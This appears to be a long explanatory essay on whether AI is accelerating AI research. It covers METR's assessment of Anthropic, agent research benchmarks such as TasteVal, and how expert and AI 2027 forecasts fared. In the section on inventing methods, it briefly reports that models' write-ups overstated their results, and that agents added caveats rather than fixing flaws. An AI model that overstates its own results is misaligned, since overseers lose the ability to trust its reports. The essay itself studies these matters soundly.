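AI researchers usually propose a method, implement it in code, run an experiment, interpret the result and then choose the next experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, such as deciding what to run and what to try next. AI now does much of the engineering. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. Running an experiment takes little human effort, but it still takes computing time, however quickly the code was written. Models can also propose experiments and interpret results, though much less reliably.

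The steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and coding takes up 80 of them, so f = 0.8. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 8 days. The other 20 days of work remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times as fast.

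This answer is right only if the steps happen one after another, the project still needs the same amount of each kind of work, and AI's code needs no extra checking. None of these is quite true of research. Checking faulty code lowers the gain. But when AI makes coding quick, researchers can test five ideas instead of spending a week arguing about which one to test, though they then need computing time for five experiments.

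A company's code output roughly indicates how strict the bottleneck is. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this, though some of his colleagues disagree with the model. If coding took half of people's time and every line still needed the same amount of other work, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. A larger rise would mean that people had changed how they work. It would not prove that progress had sped up by as much, since much of the extra code might go into ideas that turn out to be useless.

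### What the companies report

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

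The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

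Recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speed-up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, a change in method that is not evidence of AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

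Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for such work. This makes its judgement more credible than a company's announcement, but it is still an opinion about evidence that other experts have not seen.

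The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

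#### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that to double its rate of progress, a company must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve through more training computation as well as better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

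Finding new methods requires both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to roughly ten times because a faster lab also runs out of easy ideas sooner.

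Under the bottleneck formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of researchers' work, even if it makes that part instantaneous. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports deserve little weight. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and said that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

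If one starts from the estimate of 1.4, better methods would have to arrive only 1.8 times as fast, which by the same arithmetic takes about 3.2 times the labour. In the 100-day project, AI could provide that much by making coding ten times faster, even if it sped up nothing else. The public evidence therefore fits both the possibility that AI has transformed nearly every part of Anthropic's research and the possibility that it mainly writes code quickly.

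#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

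If successful tasks took no staff time and people redid every failure from scratch, work on tasks of this length would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9. The factor would be 4.8 for monitoring and 1.3 for the serving code. Real gains would be smaller because staff have to write instructions and check the results. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% success rate is weak evidence about the work they keep for themselves.

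OpenAI's researchers were also getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This ratio measures how much the agents work, which is a poor guide to how much they achieve.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

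In a 29 November article in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His account and the October finding could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if it shortened the time between releases without making models improve faster each year. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on a series of scores, while the interview gives one executive's judgement of the cause.

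Public records provide evidence that doesn't depend on any company. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records for nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two long-running efforts to train a small language model and an image classifier more efficiently. LLMs contributed to both, but neither record showed a clear change in its rate of improvement, unlike those for software vulnerabilities and mathematics. The note calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI had already done well on individual optimisation problems. The note dates from August, so it may have missed the newest models' effects.

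### Choosing the next experiment

An AI that can speed up code may not be able to decide what to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and improving pretrained models, and each allowed 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules without AI advice, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

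The main score compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were few tasks and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 was therefore probably better than the experts at this kind of work, but it is unclear by how much.

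The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and they now match an expert's result much sooner than they used to. The quality of the best result they can reach in 40 hours has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions. Some followed a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few modified a component. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. Experts could therefore do well on these tasks without inventing anything, so the test provides little evidence about whether the models could invent something if they had to.

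Every task also came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When the team withheld the score on four tasks and told the model only that one existed, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

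The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

Models are also learning to predict the results of some experiments without running them. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible given random variation. An accurate prediction saves the computing time the experiment would have used, so this skill could ease a bottleneck that faster coding does not address.

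*TasteVal* gives researchers a problem to work on, but the ability to choose a worthwhile problem is harder to score. Anthropic built a test called TASTE, in which the test-taker picks the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. A model trained on such answers would partly be learning one group's preferences.

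### Inventing a method and finishing a project

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had cut an error rate from 20% to 10%, 15% of that gain would cut it only to 18.5%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it.

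A successful published method is a demanding standard, since most researchers who looked for one would also have failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader standard in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that LLMs adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

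The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled those the original authors had started with, but the agents went wrong by abandoning them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals. When these failed, it made what a reviewer called "a huge leap" and concluded that no such signal would work.

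Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. They had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviewers might help improve agents, because a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. But they cannot tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

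The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and found nearly all the same faults, so the faults probably don't come only from Opus 4.8 and its harness.

*TasteVal* also tested Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. It could therefore choose experiments almost as well as an expert and still fail at an open-ended project. In *TasteVal*, a rising score showed that an approach was working, but when an experiment fails in an open-ended project, the researcher has to decide whether the idea was bad or the test was too small. The agents repeatedly concluded that the idea was bad.

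### From better research to faster progress

Even a large advantage in choosing experiments may only moderately increase a company's pace. *TasteVal*'s score works like a multiplier on experimental computing. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, 2.3 times the computing makes discovery about 1.5 times as fast, since √2.3 ≈ 1.5. If better methods supply half of overall progress, overall progress then speeds up by only about a quarter. Hiring people or buying more chips could have a similar effect without any help from AI, so a company's pace alone is weak evidence of how much its AI contributes.

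Progress could still compound, because better models can help build the next ones sooner. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate leads to superintelligence within a year, but her argument that easy ideas run out is a reason to doubt that extrapolation. Human staff numbers keep growing at roughly their old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

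Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of leading AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a well-defined score. AI can already speed up much of the work if steady improvement is enough, as Amodei expects. If LLMs need replacing, the agents tested so far are unlikely to invent the replacement, but LeCun's engineers can use them to write code and choose experiments for a rival design. Progress in LLMs may therefore also speed up the development of the systems meant to replace them.

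## Surveys of experts and the record of past forecasts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, invited its community to answer a survey about the future of the field, and 475 people took part. AAAI (2025) reported in March that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

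About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Around a fifth were students. Respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical of the field. They could also choose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and physical bodies. If the response rate for the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people.

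Their other answers suggest what they think is missing. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as a person, which is close to Marcus's view. Of those who answered on robots, 75% considered a physical body important for the future of AI research, which is closer to LeCun's.

### What "scaling" and "AGI" mean to respondents

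Journalists often presented the result as a judgment on language models. The Decoder ran the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and Fortune (2025) used the survey to support LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Applying a result about "current AI approaches" to LLMs is reasonable, since people who doubt that scaling all of today's methods will work presumably doubt that scaling one of them will. Omitting the word "scaling" changes the meaning more. A researcher who expects an LLM with lasting memory to reach AGI could still have answered "unlikely", because adding memory is not scaling. "Current" also meant something different at the time of the survey, when reasoning models were only a few months old.

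Survey answers about dates are just as sensitive to wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents were asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2116. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also be able to do every job.

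Sarma and colleagues say the 69-year gap exists because the second milestone also requires economic deployment. But Grace's team told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so much of the gap seems to come from whether people picture tasks or jobs. Compared with a survey one year earlier, the date for tasks had also moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer. Such large shifts show that researchers were surprised, and they make the estimates a poor guide to when either milestone will arrive.

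The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. It defines AGI more exactly, as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

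According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who holds both median views therefore gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), and would expect the chance to reach 50% some years later.

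The panel's question about how fast AI would progress by 2030 had a similar problem. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" progress best described what had happened. The average expert answer was 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would and otherwise no one would.

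### The Riemann hypothesis and other surprises

In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, met the forecast's condition in November 2026.

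A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. One such score is weak evidence, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers also suggested that such a result was far off. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054.

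Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites that survey as evidence in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though in his view only slightly.

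| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
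| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low but still higher than most, so the typical panellist was even further off. He blames part of his error on misreading how benchmark scores rise. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. After three months the score is about 4%, which looks like slow progress. After a year it is 25%, and after two years 84%. Someone who extended the first three months' gain of two percentage points would have predicted about 18% after two years.

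Todd didn't choose the measures at random, which limits what the comparison can show. Many come from the panel on which he was a forecaster, and he made only five formal forecasts there. Most of the measures are benchmark scores or revenue, and several of the benchmarks depend on the same advance in reasoning models, so anyone who failed to foresee it would miss on all of those. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. He does report his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

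The forecasters did well on the economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that it has had no large effect.

#### The company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Being off by up to a factor of three may matter little in a debate about whether AGI is decades away, but it matters a lot to an employer deciding whom to hire.

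*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less favorable record. Only one of the five predictions settled by September had come true. The correct prediction was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The incorrect ones include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

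One in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right, because the website's editors look for the boldest predictions. The two records are compatible. Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which tended to be too low. The failed predictions on the website mostly overestimated how soon or how far AI would replace or outdo people at work.

### A tournament with questions set in advance

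The Forecasting Research Institute ran a cleaner test, because it wrote its questions in 2022, before anyone knew which areas would advance fastest. It asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters for predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

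| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' expectations over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. The true figure is much lower because the rapid improvement of LLMs contributed to all four results.

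The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, expecting much faster progress than occurred in hydrogen made with renewable electricity and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was that these machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

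Forecasters who followed AI closely could do better, at least one year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about capability than most researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

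| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human reference) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
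| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is slightly overstated. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The organisers had shown them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold annual growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have produced only $19 billion.

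Experts can still underestimate a visible trend. In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert on the Institute's panel predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same experts put the first eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the superforecasters put it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take about six months if the 80% horizon doubles every four and a half months, as METR recently estimated for the 50% horizon, or about ten months at the older seven-month pace. The experts' forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown. They may be right, but in the 2022 tournament, departing from the trend in this way did not generally make forecasts more accurate.

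### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is among the most ambitious detailed forecasts. It presents a scenario that follows AI month by month to superhuman systems in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario includes many numerical predictions with dates, so anyone can check them.

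In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measure a multiplier, where 1 means progress exactly as fast as the scenario. A change that took eight months instead of the predicted six would get 0.75. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

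The overall figure combines results that differ widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

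The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they grouped related predictions and averaged the groups. Averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They chose the method that made their own scenario look worse, which makes the grading more believable. Even so, they had to correct an erroneous curve in one of their published graphs. METR's time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that original curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of their central model.

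Progress can be slower than *AI 2027* predicted and still faster than nearly everyone expected. Suppose most people expected a milestone in 24 months, *AI 2027* predicted it in nine, and it took 12. Progress would then be twice as fast as most people expected and 75% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. François Chollet said in September 2026 that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, which is consistent with progress at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

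Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have since changed their minds about whether events are running ahead of it or behind it. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved such dates about a year and a half earlier. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up its own development by a factor of about 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

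Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a leading company will reach the point in 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Other forecasters made similar changes in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. These changes are largely reactions to one METR estimate, so counting each as separate evidence of faster progress would be a mistake. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, and outsiders cannot fully check it.

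### How the sceptics have done

Marcus has made more checkable forecasts than most critics, and his record is mixed. His worst miss is in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the kind of progress that followed. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. He now says that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check proofs. That explanation may be correct, but the proof checker Lean was already available in 2025, so he could have allowed for it.

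Marcus did better on reliability. In January 2025 he predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year but that the agents would be far from reliable outside very narrow uses. This was more accurate than Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce. However, *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as impressive but "in practice unreliable", so Marcus's correct prediction is only weak evidence for his view over that scenario.

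Marcus also correctly predicted that profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money that year, but their revenue grew nearly fivefold. A company can lose money because nobody wants its product or because it is spending heavily to meet demand, so the accuracy of his profit forecast gives little support to his view of the technology.

#### The bet with Miles Brundage

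At the end of 2024, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to summarise them and answer questions about the characters. The others are to:

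- write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
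- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

AI must do the last three with little or no human help. There are only seven other tasks, so Brundage cannot win unless AI completes at least one of the three.

The bet is still open. Recent results help Brundage most on video games, where GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, and on converting proofs into a form a computer can check. The Riemann proof is the obvious candidate for a discovery of the highest rank, but Alpöge guided much of the work, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The requirement for bug-free code is also strict, since professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug.

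Marcus could have accepted these odds without being confident of winning. The bet is financially worthwhile for him if he has more than about a 9% chance of winning, since 2,000/22,000 ≈ 0.09, whereas Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure. Brundage may have accepted such poor odds because he wanted a public test, but if he loses, the result will show only that AI fell short of a very high standard.

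#### LeCun's predictions

Most of LeCun's best-known claims have no deadline. He could keep defending his statement that scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level AI no matter how many new models are released, because he can say of each that it isn't at human level or that its developers did more than scale it.

He has occasionally been more specific. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year and a half, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this example. He was wrong that text lacks this information, though his general point may still hold for knowledge that a robot needs and people never write down.

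At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. Companies have not moved to something else so far. One strength of the forecast is that people can check it in January 2030, although they may still disagree about what "of the current kind" includes, for the same reason that researchers disagree about the meaning of "scaling".

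### What a track record can show

Someone who misjudged the speed of progress may still be right that it will stop short of AGI. How much the mistake should count against that view depends on what a limit would have led them to expect. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that LLMs have such a limit, and gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027 if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. After the Riemann proof, she should lower her belief in a limit to 33%, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

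If she had believed only in a limit on household robots, the proof would hardly change her mind. A sceptic can protect any claim by removing everything that might soon prove it false, but if no result can count against a claim, no result can support it. Landgrebe and Smith made a testable prediction when they said that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine to converse convincingly. They were wrong, but their later predictions about continually renewed tests deserve more attention because people can check them.

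Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also weak evidence of accuracy about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views about long-term risks, whether from AI or other sources. Among the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether that progress will lead to AGI.

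The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would count against both groups' forecasts, though the answer also depends on what Bostrom means by AGI.

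## What each view implies for AI as a tool

People who distrust every forecast of AGI still have to decide how much work to give AI now and how closely to check it. A person using AI as a tool sets the goal and judges the result before acting on it. An AI agent takes many steps toward a goal without waiting for approval of each one.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on the difference between tool and agent AIs. Both first calculate which action would best serve some objective. A tool then shows that action to its user, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool by this definition because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

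Whether a system is a tool or an agent is separate from how capable it is. Google Maps compares routes better than most people can, but it doesn't drive. A robot vacuum cleaner acts alone but can do very little. In Buntz (2026), *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, Marcus calls AlphaFold 3 his favourite AI. It predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules, and biologists decide what to do with the predictions. The same LLM can be either a tool or an agent. Claude is a tool when it answers a question about tax law, and an agent when a harness lets it log in to a government website and file a return. In practice the difference is one of degree, because it depends on how much a system does between human checks.

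### What the main views expect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to adopt it over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates inventing a method, such as the LLM, from building products with it and from changing how people work. A "normal" technology can still be important, even if its benefits take decades to arrive. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

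Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health-software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that input can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, alarms that alert a person when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think either the approver would approve everything without checking or the company would lose business to a competitor that skipped the step. They expect that as AI improves, more human work will consist of specifying tasks and supervising machines.

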